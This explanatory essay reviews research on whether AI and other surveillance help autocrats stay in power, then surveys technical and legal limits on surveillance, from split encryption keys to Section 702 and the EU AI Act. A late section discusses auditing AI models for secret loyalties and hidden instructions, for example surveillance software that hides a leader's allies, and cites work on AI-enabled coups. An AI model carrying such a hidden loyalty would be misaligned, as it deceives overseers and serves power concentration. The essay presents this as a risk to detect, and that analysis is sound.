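Researchers have tested parts of the claim that surveillance entrenches rulers, mostly with data from China and the former communist states of Eastern Europe. Some evidence suggests that surveillance reduces local unrest and increases political arrests. Researchers still disagree about whether it keeps rulers in office longer.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
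|---|---|
| Unrest leads governments to buy surveillance technology | Measured within China and across countries |
| Surveillance helps police detain opponents | Measured in China, with incomplete prisoner data |
| People who feel watched say and do less | Measured in a few countries |
| Surveillance reduces protest | Measured for local unrest in China, unclear in communist Poland |
| Less local protest keeps rulers in power longer | Argued only |
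| Watching officials prevents coups | Argued only |
| Stronger AI makes these effects larger | Argued only |

### Face recognition and unrest in China

The most direct test is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues. The economists used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from companies that make face recognition software.

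The study first tested whether unrest leads to purchases of police AI. When unrest in a prefecture, a level of local government below the province, rose by one standard deviation, these purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity normally varies. Police also bought more cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

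Police buy AI where there is unrest, so the places with the most AI may also have the most protests, even if it prevents some. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. Certain combinations of thunder, rain and visibility make unrest more likely in a prefecture on days when people are protesting elsewhere in China. Such weather increased unrest less in prefectures where the police already had more AI. One additional standard deviation of AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. AI and cameras together reduced it by more than half, while cameras alone made no difference.

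The estimate is imprecise. In the simplest calculation, the 95 percent margin of error runs from no reduction to a reduction of about half. A separate team located cameras in 8.2 million street-view images. It also found fewer protests in Chinese cities with more face recognition, but no reliable citywide effect from cameras alone.

A bigger weakness is that the purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. Face recognition bought by hospitals, banks and schools had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run cities. But a worried local government might recruit more informants in the same year it buys software. The informants would not appear in the contracts, and the study's estimate of the software's effect would include theirs. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

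### Who buys surveillance AI abroad

The contracts also helped the companies. Firms that won their first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years and became about three times as likely to start exporting.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 AI trade deals from 2008 to 2021. China sold the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Among the 100 largest economies, established democracies made an average of 18 purchases each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies.

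Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China's AI exports were about 22 percentage points more likely to go to autocracies and weak democracies than to established democracies. American AI exports showed no such difference. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy AI from China in years of unrest, and the quality of their elections tended to decline at the same time.

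This is good evidence that governments turn to surveillance when they feel threatened, but much weaker evidence that the technology damaged the elections. A ruler who already intends to cheat might buy cameras and harass the opposition as parts of the same plan.

### More arrests and slower growth in welfare

A government that cannot tell its determined opponents from people who are only dissatisfied may have to keep everyone content with, for example, pensions and hospitals. If it can identify the determined opponents, arresting them may be cheaper. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, tested this idea on the Golden Shield, a Chinese police program that began in 1998.

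The program's first phase connected population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and train stations. If someone on a blacklist of petitioners bought a ticket to Beijing, the system notified the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. The second phase added street cameras. Counties received the systems at different times, so Xu compared changes in spending and arrests between counties with and without them.

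After the first phase, counties with a completed system spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than counties without one. Their welfare spending still rose, but more slowly. In the counties that tested the camera systems, the number of political prisoners nearly doubled relative to the average. The average county detained only 0.13 people a year for political reasons, so the increase amounts to about one more prisoner per county every ten years, or roughly 60 a year across all 660 test counties.

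Xu's data have limits. Human rights groups compiled the lists of prisoners and must have missed some. The security budgets also pay for ordinary policing, and the spending figures end in 2007, two years after the first phase. The study measures what officials did but doesn't show whether the arrests prevented any protests.

By 2017 the test counties had no more political prisoners than the other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most activists, or that activists had learned to hide. These explanations have opposite implications for how well surveillance works, and the data cannot distinguish between them.

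A government that has its opponents' names can punish them without AI. Xu cites Venezuela, where President Hugo Chávez's government obtained a list of several million voters who had tried to remove him in 2004. It distributed the names to officials in a simple computer program, and the voters' earnings fell by about 5 percent.

### Self-censorship

Surveillance may also silence people whom the police never contact. To look for this effect, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA. Views fell by 20 to 30 percent, depending on the comparison, and Penney found no similar drop for other groups of articles.

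Some of that drop may have happened anyway, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew readers to articles on terrorism, and their interest would have faded by summer. Avoiding an encyclopedia article is also very different from staying away from a protest.

Xu later compared digital surveillance with human spying in China, using an experiment, a national survey and the aftermath of a 2015 explosion in the city of Tianjin. According to Rutgers (2022), which publicized a talk on the research, both kinds of surveillance discouraged people from taking part in politics. Xu expects digital surveillance to meet less resistance because it is less intrusive.

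Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that they get used to it and learn what they can safely ignore. People cannot react to surveillance they do not know about, and Guo and Kostka note in *Knowing Is Disturbing* that authoritarian governments conceal much of their digital control and use propaganda to make it seem normal. Surveys that find little opposition to surveillance may therefore partly reflect how little people know about it.

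*Surveillance Silences the Informed* (2026) examines self-censorship in Kazakhstan. If well-informed people are the most likely to keep quiet, as the title indicates, surveillance could suppress more dissent than a count of silent people would show, because others may rely on them for information.

### Informers in East Germany and Poland

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied how Stasi informers affected East German society. They compared neighboring counties on either side of a district border. Each Stasi district office had its own recruitment strategy, but the central government in East Berlin set the same laws and economic policies on both sides. Comparing all places with many and few informers could have misled them, because the Stasi might have recruited more people where residents were already hostile.

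In surveys after reunification, people from East German counties that had more informers trusted strangers less and took less interest in politics. A one-standard-deviation increase in informers per resident, equal to more than a third of the average, lowered monthly income by €84 and raised the share of time spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points.

These findings show that surveillance did harm, but they do not show that it protected the government. East Germans still built a mass movement in 1989, even though distrust should make organizing harder. The method assumes that Stasi offices differed only in their use of informers. If offices that recruited heavily also treated people more harshly in other ways, that treatment caused some of the harm.

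In communist Poland, surveillance at first seemed to have encouraged protest. Two political scientists compared secret police postings with strikes by the Solidarity trade union in the industrial region of Upper Silesia. Communities with more officers had more strikes but less sabotage. The researchers suggested that surveillance angered people, and that suspected informers joined protests to prove their loyalty.

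To test whether the officers had caused the strikes, the researchers used differences in how many local priests the secret police had recruited. A correction to *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski, 2024) fixed an error in this test. The effect on strikes shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer distinguishable from chance, but the effect on sabotage remained. The Polish data therefore only weakly support the idea that surveillance provokes protest, and they do not show that it prevents protest.

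### Pei's case for people over technology

In *The Sentinel State*, Minxin Pei argues that China's control depends more on organization than on cameras. The Communist Party has branches in workplaces, universities and neighborhoods, and their members can watch people, question them and pressure their families. Using figures from 30 local governments, Pei estimates that 0.73 to 1.1 percent of the population, perhaps as many as 15 million people, are informants.

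The share of the population that informs for the government in China is close to that in East Germany, where about 1 percent of people informed for the Stasi in the 1980s. The share of informants alone therefore cannot explain why East Germany's government fell and China's is still in power. China has also had decades of fast economic growth, and no foreign patron whose withdrawal could bring the government down.

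Pei's argument implies that a government that imports Chinese cameras but lacks millions of party members to follow up on the footage gets only part of the Chinese system. Under the Golden Shield, for example, an alert about a train ticket achieved nothing until an officer went to the station.

*AI-tocracy* had no data on informants, so it does not refute Pei. The two explanations are also compatible. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*, describe a government that merges digital technology with grassroots organizations. If software identifies which residents a neighborhood official should visit, the software and the official make each other more useful. To separate the effects of software and informants, researchers would need to compare places with equal numbers of informants but different amounts of software, and informant numbers are mostly secret.

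### Rulers misled by their own data

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could make autocrats worse informed. An AI system learns from records of what people say and do. Under a repressive government, people hide their opinions and censors delete many of those they express. A system trained on what remains may report that the public is content. The ruler then has no reason to change course, and people who see critics punished hide their views even more carefully.

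Eddie Yang tested part of this argument in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using Chinese censorship data. AI was less accurate at identifying posts to censor when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Accuracy fell further during crises, when people said more of what they thought and when a government most needs the system. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but data from freer societies helped. Xu also accepts that repression can make people hide their views, but suggests governments can limit this by keeping arrests quiet.

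The argument is stronger for opinions, which people may hide out of fear, than for physical records. Cameras can read the license plate of a frightened driver as easily as anyone else's. A government might therefore misjudge public opinion and still be able to follow a known opponent across a city.

Accurate reports also don't help if leaders ignore them. In the summer of 1989, Stasi reports described widespread discontent. On August 31, ten weeks before the Berlin Wall opened, the Stasi's minister, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether another uprising like that of June 17, 1953, was about to break out. One assured him that it was not, adding, "that's what we're here for."

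### Mass protest in heavily monitored states

On November 24, 2022, an apartment fire killed ten people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Many Chinese people blamed Covid restrictions for trapping the victims. Protests began in Urumqi, in one of the most closely monitored regions in the world, and spread within days to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Some protesters called for Xi Jinping to step down. On December 7 the government dropped most of its Covid controls, although the virus was already spreading too fast for them to work well.

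The surveillance system failed to prevent the protests. One likely reason is that the fire angered people in many cities at the same moment. Detaining organizers beforehand works only against planned protests, and many of these protesters had planned nothing until that week. Afterwards, *The New York Times* reported, police used face recognition and phone data to find people who had taken part.

Bangladesh's government fell despite having a national center for intercepting phone and internet traffic. In July 2024 students protested against quotas for government jobs. The authorities shut down the internet, and security forces killed hundreds of people, but the protests grew. By early August the government could see its opponents in the street but lacked soldiers willing to shoot them. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India on August 5, after the army decided not to fire on the crowds.

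*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues that AI's political effects depend heavily on a country's institutions, the strength of its civil society and how its government adopts the technology. The cases from China and Bangladesh fit this view, but they are a biased sample because journalists have nothing to report when police prevent a protest. The cases show that surveillance does not guarantee a ruler's safety, but they cannot show how often it helps.

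### Why survival in office is hard to measure

*AI-tocracy* and Xu's study compare places within China. These places share a national government, so comparing them cannot show whether surveillance helps that government last. Fewer protests in one prefecture might also mean that people protested in a neighboring one instead, which would make the national effect smaller than the local one.

Comparing countries is difficult because governments rarely fall. The 100 largest economies in the export study include 52 autocracies and weak democracies. Suppose half of them buy a lot of surveillance technology and half buy little, and that each low-surveillance government has a 5 percent chance each year of losing power to a revolt or coup. Over ten years, about 10 of these 26 governments would fall. If the technology reduced the yearly risk by a quarter, about 8 of the 26 high-surveillance governments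 would fall. Chance alone would often produce a gap of two, so even a large effect could go unnoticed.

The comparison would also be biased, because threatened rulers buy more surveillance. Surveillance might then appear to cause the instability that led rulers to buy it.

### Why purchases are a poor measure of use

Most of these studies count purchases or completed installations because those records are public. *AI-tocracy* gives each contract equal weight, so a contract in Heilongjiang province for a face recognition system covering at least 30 million people counts the same as a contract for a single police station. Its main analysis also leaves out purchases by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of police AI contracts in Xinjiang. The export study has even less detail, with prices for only about 5 percent of the deals.

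Even a perfect list of contracts would not show how the equipment was used after delivery. Cameras break, staff may never learn to use the software, and a city may use a "safe city" system mainly to direct traffic. Counting such equipment as surveillance would tend to hide a real effect. Governments can also expand surveillance without buying anything new, by connecting existing cameras, extending a retention period or running a free open-weight model on stored video. A study of contracts would miss these changes.

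Records of how surveillance is used are much better evidence than contracts, but governments publish them far less often. American plate reader logs record who searched for which car and the reason the officer gave, and leaked bulletins from Xinjiang link a week of automated alerts to thousands of detentions. The governments most likely to misuse surveillance also have the most reason to keep such records secret.

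### How far older findings apply to stronger AI

None of the studies of protest and arrests covers the AI models available today. The contracts in *AI-tocracy* end in 2019, Xu's data end in 2017, and the Stasi was dissolved in 1990. The camera systems that Xu linked to more political arrests came into use between 2008 and 2012. If those systems could increase arrests, better ones probably could too, but the effect might be much larger or smaller.

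There are reasons to expect AI surveillance to have a larger effect than these studies found. Face recognition mainly finds people the police are already looking for, whereas police can use a language model to search millions of messages for possible new suspects. The studies may also understate the effect of a system adopted across a whole country, because activists can't avoid it by moving to the next city.

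Other findings suggest that surveillance has limits as a tool of political control. Police still have to act on what the software finds, and a force that can question only a few suspects gains little from a list ten times as long. People may also adapt, as they may have done in Xu's test counties. If Yang is right, fear and censorship could do the most damage to the most advanced uses of AI, because those uses depend on guessing what people think.

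The social damage done in East Germany may be the effect least likely to carry over to AI surveillance. Informers were friends and colleagues, so anyone who suspected surveillance had reason to distrust the people around them. Cameras and phone records don't involve that kind of betrayal. AI surveillance might therefore damage trust between citizens less, which could leave them better able to organize. But it might also cause less of the anger that made the Stasi a target in 1989.

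## Technical and legal limits on surveillance

Surveillance gives someone power only if every step from recording to action works, so a limit at any step can block it. Engineers can make a sensor less precise or delete its records early, and lawmakers can require a judge's approval for a search. Most of these limits work well if the government accepts them, but far fewer would hold against a government trying to get around them.

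### Sensors that record less

Encrypting WiFi beamforming feedback would keep strangers from reading it, and devices could also report the angles that describe the signal less precisely. The WiFi standard already allows a device to round some of these angles to one of 512 values, 0.7 degrees apart, or to one of 16, 22.5 degrees apart. It is unclear how coarse the rounding would have to be to hide a person's walk. In the BFId experiment, discarding many of the feedback reports barely reduced the accuracy of identification, so mild rounding might slow the network without protecting anyone.

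Operators could limit a mobile mast's sensing to the resolution its task requires. *RF Hardware Reconfigurability for Privacy-Preserving Integrated Sensing and Communication* (Sen, Dass and colleagues) lists 3GPP's targets for different uses. Detecting a person indoors requires a distance resolution of only 10 meters, while recognizing hand gestures requires 0.375 meters. Resolution equals c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, so detecting a person takes 15 MHz and recognizing gestures takes 400 MHz. An operator with permission only to detect intruders could therefore limit its sensing to 15 MHz. Outsiders would struggle to check this, because the mast still uses its full bandwidth for calls and data, and they cannot see how much of the echo the software analyzes.

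Sen and colleagues also propose a physical switch that turns off a phone's sensing but leaves calls and data working. Software would offer finer control, so an owner could allow sensing in the street but not at home. A colored light that apps could not alter would show when sensing was on. Owners would have to trust the manufacturer to wire the switch correctly, though outside experts could inspect it. The switch controls only one phone, so an owner who turned off sensing could still be sensed by a nearby mast.

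Several designs in the survey by Günlü and colleagues disrupt sensing by eavesdroppers. For example, a mast can add artificial noise to its signal, or distort it so that a person seems to be in any of several places. The operator knows these changes and can correct for them, so the designs protect people from strangers with radio receivers, but not from the operator or a government that gives the operator orders.

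Electricity meters could do much of a utility's arithmetic themselves. A meter with 15-minute intervals produces 2,880 readings in a 30-day month. If the utility charges three prices depending on the time of day, the meter could add up its own readings and send three totals. To manage the grid, utilities mostly need the combined use of a street or building, and meters can supply that without revealing any one home:

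| Home | Actual use (kWh) | Random number added | Figure sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowal | 2 | +40 | 42 |
| Neighbor A | 3 | −15 | −12 |
| Neighbor B | 5 | −25 | −20 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Each pair of meters agrees on a random number, which one meter adds to its reading and the other subtracts, so the random numbers cancel in the total. The utility learns that the building used 10 kWh but cannot infer anything about Kowal's flat from the figure 42. Whoever can update the meters' software could end this arrangement remotely, and most customers would not notice.

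### Consent to 6G sensing

Dass, Zolotavkin and Köpsell, in *Privacy Preserving Integrated Sensing and Communication Architecture for 6G Networks*, propose building legal checks into the mobile network. Suppose a city asks an operator to count the pedestrians in a square:

1. The network's control function receives the request and asks a policy function whether the rules allow sensing there, and on what conditions.
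2. A transparency function works out how to inform the people in the square, and a consent function how to ask them if the law requires it.
3. A privacy function decides how often and how finely the masts may sense, and whether software must anonymize the data.
4. The masts take their measurements, a processing function turns them into a count, and the city receives the count.
5. The network keeps a record of the session and the policies that applied.

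Masts could broadcast the notice to the operator's own customers, whose phones could then choose another network. Other operators could pass the notice on to their own customers. People with no operator could check a proposed app or public website that shows who is sensing and where.

A website gives such people little choice. Kowal, who left her phone in the car, would have to look up the square before walking across it, and her only way to refuse might be to take another street. The network also cannot easily exclude one person, because its signal reaches everyone in the area. Deleting her echo would first require finding out which echo was hers, and so identifying someone who had asked not to be tracked. Announcing a new use of old data raises a similar problem. Dass and colleagues note that the operator would need to store the data and details of the people involved to inform them again.

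Günlü and colleagues suggest that operators get authorization from public authorities before sensing in public places. This can restrain companies, but it cannot protect people from the authorities that grant the authorization. Günlü and colleagues also say that the unsolved problems include who owns bystanders' data, how people can withdraw permission and how to conduct outside audits.

### Deleting records early

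New Hampshire requires police to delete plate readings within three minutes unless they lead to a wanted vehicle or an arrest. Since July 2025, Virginia has let police keep readings for up to 21 days. Police can still follow a car live under either rule, but a three-minute limit leaves them almost no record of where it went last week. Cameras could also check plates against a list of wanted vehicles on the device and store only the matches.

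Deleting surveillance data early protects people from future governments as well as the present one. However, an administrator may be able to extend the retention period by changing a setting, and another agency may already have copied the data. An auditor could check for a longer retention period by driving a test car past the cameras and searching the system for it after the deletion deadline, but this would not reveal a secret copy.

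### Dividing the power to search

Where a warrant is required, police need a judge's approval to search records, but most databases work the same way with or without one. Encryption can enforce this requirement by preventing any single office from searching the records alone.

Suppose a city encrypts its license plate archive, and the key is the number 50. The city chooses a random line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 50, such as y = 50 + 7x. It gives the police the point (1, 57), a court the point (2, 64), and an ombudsman the point (3, 71). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key. One of them alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this method in 1979, and real systems use it with very large numbers.

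The offices that each hold part of the key also have to be independent. Under the US government's 1993 Clipper chip plan for encrypted phones, two agencies would each have held half of every phone's key, but both answered to the president. An office could also copy the whole archive once it was unlocked. Giving each camera a new key every day would reduce this risk, because a search would unlock only the days and places it covered.

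### A public record of secret searches

Police databases usually log searches, but whoever controls the log may be able to edit it. In a tamper-evident log, software calculates a short fingerprint for each entry from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an old entry therefore changes every fingerprint after it. A newspaper or university that keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change without reading any entries.

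The log itself cannot simply be public, because suspects would look themselves up. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle and colleagues designed a system for US courts that keeps surveillance orders secret but lets outsiders check them. If Kowal were the suspect, it might work like this:

1. A judge signs an order for a month of her phone records. The court's computer posts a commitment to a public log. A commitment is like a sealed envelope, since nobody can read the order inside and the judge cannot change it later. A public cover sheet might give only the date and type of order.
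2. The police send their request to the phone company and post a commitment to it. They add a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces anyone that the request stays within the order without revealing either document.
3. The company checks the log, supplies the records, and posts a commitment to what it handed over.
4. The courts publish totals without revealing their individual figures. Each court splits its number of orders into random parts and gives one part to each of the others. Every court adds up the parts it holds, and the sum of those results is the true total.
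5. When the secrecy period ends, the judge unseals the order, and anyone can check that it matches the commitment.

Frankle and colleagues showed that the cryptography was fast enough for the whole federal judiciary. The system depends on phone companies refusing any request that has no matching entry in the log. That safeguard would be missing in Russia, where the security services run the taps themselves. The system also checks only whether the police obeyed the order, so it would not reveal a judge who approved every request.

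### Carpenter and Chatrie

Under the American third-party doctrine, people lose the Fourth Amendment's protection for information they hand to a company, such as their bank records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this rule to phone location records that police had obtained from a robbery suspect's mobile operators without a warrant. The Court ruled that obtaining a week of such records is a search, so police generally need a warrant. It reasoned that location records reveal far more than bank records and that people can hardly live without a phone.

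*Carpenter* left open whether police could freely get records covering a shorter period. In *Chatrie*, which concerned a Virginia geofence warrant, the government argued that two hours of records revealed too little to count as a search. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three on June 29, 2026. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. The police had also been able to choose their two hours from a complete record, so the time limit did little to restrain them.

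The Court left it to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie may not benefit even if the warrant was invalid. The trial judge found that it violated the Constitution but still let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

Even a strict rule on evidence matters only if there is a trial. An official who uses surveillance data to identify people at a rally and have them fired never needs to show it to a judge.

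### Plate readers in court

Courts have been more lenient about plate readers. In 2020 the highest court of Massachusetts ruled that four cameras on the bridges to Cape Cod revealed too little about a driver to require a warrant, but said that using enough cameras in enough places would require one. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled for Norfolk, Virginia, in the lawsuit over the city's network of more than 170 Flock cameras, also because the cameras did not capture enough of people's movements.

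Chatrie could help either drivers or police in later cases about plate readers. Drivers can argue that a search of a nationwide database is intrusive even if it returns only a few sightings. Police can reply that the U.S. Supreme Court stressed how phones follow people into private homes, whereas plate readers record cars on public roads. Germany's Constitutional Court took a stricter view in 2018, holding that checking a plate intrudes on the driver's rights even if the system finds no match and deletes the reading at once. Police there may still use plate readers, but they need a sufficient reason.

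### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' calls, emails and messages from American companies without a court order for each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI receives data on about 3 percent of the targets and can search that data for information about Americans without a warrant.

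The FBI has often misused its power to search Section 702 data for Americans' communications. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists baseless searches for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2024 Congress required FBI staff to record a reason for each search for an American and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. It also required the Justice Department to audit every such search.

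These searches fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Auditors found that 98.5 percent complied with the rules in the first months after the change, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). But searches involving politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar groups rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI suggested that operational need and better training might explain the increase but had not formally studied it.

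These figures leave out some FBI searches. Since 2014 one of the FBI's main systems had let analysts filter their results by the people in a conversation. In February 2025 the Justice Department decided that each use of the filter was a new search, which needed its own reason and approval. The FBI had kept no record of how often analysts used the filter, so, as the Brennan Center points out, nobody knows the true number of searches in 2024. The board's staff thought the harm was probably small, because the filter nearly always showed messages that the first search had already found. That is plausible, but an analyst who began with a proper search for a foreigner could still have used the filter to pick out an American's messages.

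The problem seems to have continued. In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly found that the FBI, NSA and CIA were using similar tools, and The American Prospect (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reported that the court had told the agencies to re-engineer them. The court's order was still secret in early December. The oversight board has also weakened. President Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, and its staff produced the 2026 report on their own because too few members remained to vote on it.

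### How the law lapsed and the collection continued

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. The House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal, as Peller and Pecorin (2026) report in *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*. The bill included new criminal penalties for abuse but no warrant requirement. The Senate did not take it up, and Congress agreed on a 45-day extension instead.

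In June the Senate voted 47–52 against advancing a renewal. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Fails to Advance Spy Powers Tool Before Leaving DC* (2026) attributes the defeat to a dispute over Trump's choice of acting intelligence director. The House then rejected an extension, and the law lapsed on June 12.

Surveillance under Section 702 of FISA has continued because the court approved another year of it in March, and such approvals remain valid after the law expires. The agencies can keep collecting until March 17, 2027. After that, they would generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

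The leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden is holding out for major reforms, such as a warrant requirement. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defense bill.

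The foreign intelligence case for renewing Section 702 is strong. In 2025, 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing used Section 702 information from the NSA. Requiring a warrant for searches about Americans would still allow the collection of foreigners' messages, though the board's staff warn that agents who search less may miss threats.

### Data that the government buys

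Section 702 does not govern the location data that agencies buy from brokers. Chatrie may not either, because the police in that case compelled Google to hand over the data, whereas a broker sells it willingly. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

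*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that in November 2026 more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to close this gap. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases, but its law binds only state and local agencies, not the FBI or ICE.

### The EU's restrictions on live identification

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition, or any other live biometric identification at a distance, in public places. It makes exceptions for:

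- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed crimes, such as murder and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it, and they need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

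The act leaves large gaps. It does not cover systems used only for national security or defense, and it allows police to identify people later from recorded video under looser rules. Tracking an unknown pedestrian by radar does not count as biometric identification. But Günlü and colleagues warn that a mobile operator could become responsible for a high-risk system under the act if it used radio echoes to classify people's behavior or measure their vital signs.

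Hungary soon showed how a government might test the rules. In March 2025 its parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending a banned march is a minor offense and fits none of the exceptions. But if the police photographed the crowd and compared the faces afterwards, they could argue that the identification was not live. Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest that June despite a ban, and the police later said they would not take action against the marchers.

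### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Writers on power concentration also want limits on the AI that interprets the records. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents should refuse to break the law, especially when they work for the government. Such an agent would refuse to identify everyone at the tenants' meeting if the search was illegal. The main objection, which also applies to the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" terms, is that much mass surveillance is legal. An agent may also be unable to tell a real court order from a forged one. It could look for a matching entry in a public log like the one Frankle and colleagues designed, but a government that runs the model on its own computers could remove that check or switch models.

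Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups recommends auditing models for secret loyalties. An audit might catch surveillance software that hides a leader's allies from investigators. However, auditors may miss a hidden instruction if their tests never trigger it, and the government could replace the audited version afterward.

Forethought also wants several parts of government to have access to powerful AI, so that legislatures and courts can keep up with the executive. An AI auditor could probably review all 7,413 of the FBI's recorded searches in a day, but it would have missed the use of the filter, which the FBI did not log.

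In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei supports new civil liberties laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, and suggests treating some mass surveillance with powerful AI as a crime against humanity. The prospect of a trial might make officials hesitate, but only if they expect to lose power one day, and entrenched rulers have the least reason to expect that.

### Which limits would stop a determined government

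A warrant requirement and an accurate log may be enough to limit surveillance by a government that follows its own laws. If a government wants to evade those laws, the effect of each limit depends on who can remove it and whether anyone would find out.

| Limit | Who could remove it | How quickly | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted WiFi feedback | Router and device makers, through an update | Days to weeks | Yes, with an ordinary WiFi receiver |
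| Sensing switch in phones | The manufacturer, in its next model | A year or more | Perhaps, if experts open the phone |
| Coarse sensing by masts | The operator | Hours | Probably not |
| Coarse meter readings | The utility, through an update | Days | Perhaps, from the meter's radio traffic |
| Notice and consent for 6G sensing | The operator, or a government that orders secrecy | Hours | Only if they find sensing that nobody announced |
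| Short retention | The database's administrator | Minutes | Only through an audit or a leak |
| Split keys | Enough key holders acting together | Hours | Only if one of them talks |
| Tamper-evident log | An agency that searches through another system | As soon as it has one | Not from the log itself |
| Carpenter and Chatrie | The Supreme Court, or agencies that buy data instead | Years, or days for a purchase | Yes for a ruling, often not for a purchase |
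| Rules on Section 702 searches | Congress, or agency lawyers who redefine a search | Months, or a day | Yes for a new law, not for a secret interpretation |
| EU ban on live identification | EU lawmakers, or a country that claims national security | Years, or days | Yes for a new law, perhaps not for the claim |
| AI that refuses | Whoever runs the model | Hours to days | Probably not |

Legal limits on surveillance can be evaded quickly in secret, even though repealing them openly is slow. They still make evasion harder, because staff who know that a program is illegal may leak it or refuse to work on it. US law provides the same kind of check by requiring a carrier employee to activate each wiretap. This kind of check weakens as AI replaces the people who provide it.

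The strongest limits deprive a government of something it needs, such as data or decryption keys. A government cannot recover deleted license plate readings by issuing an order, and it cannot decrypt an archive if too many key holders have destroyed their parts of the key. A new government could restart the cameras the day after it took power, but it would have no usable record of who had met whom before then.

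Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative purposes. After the invasion of 1940, the German occupiers used the registers to find Jews. In March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry, but most of the cards survived.
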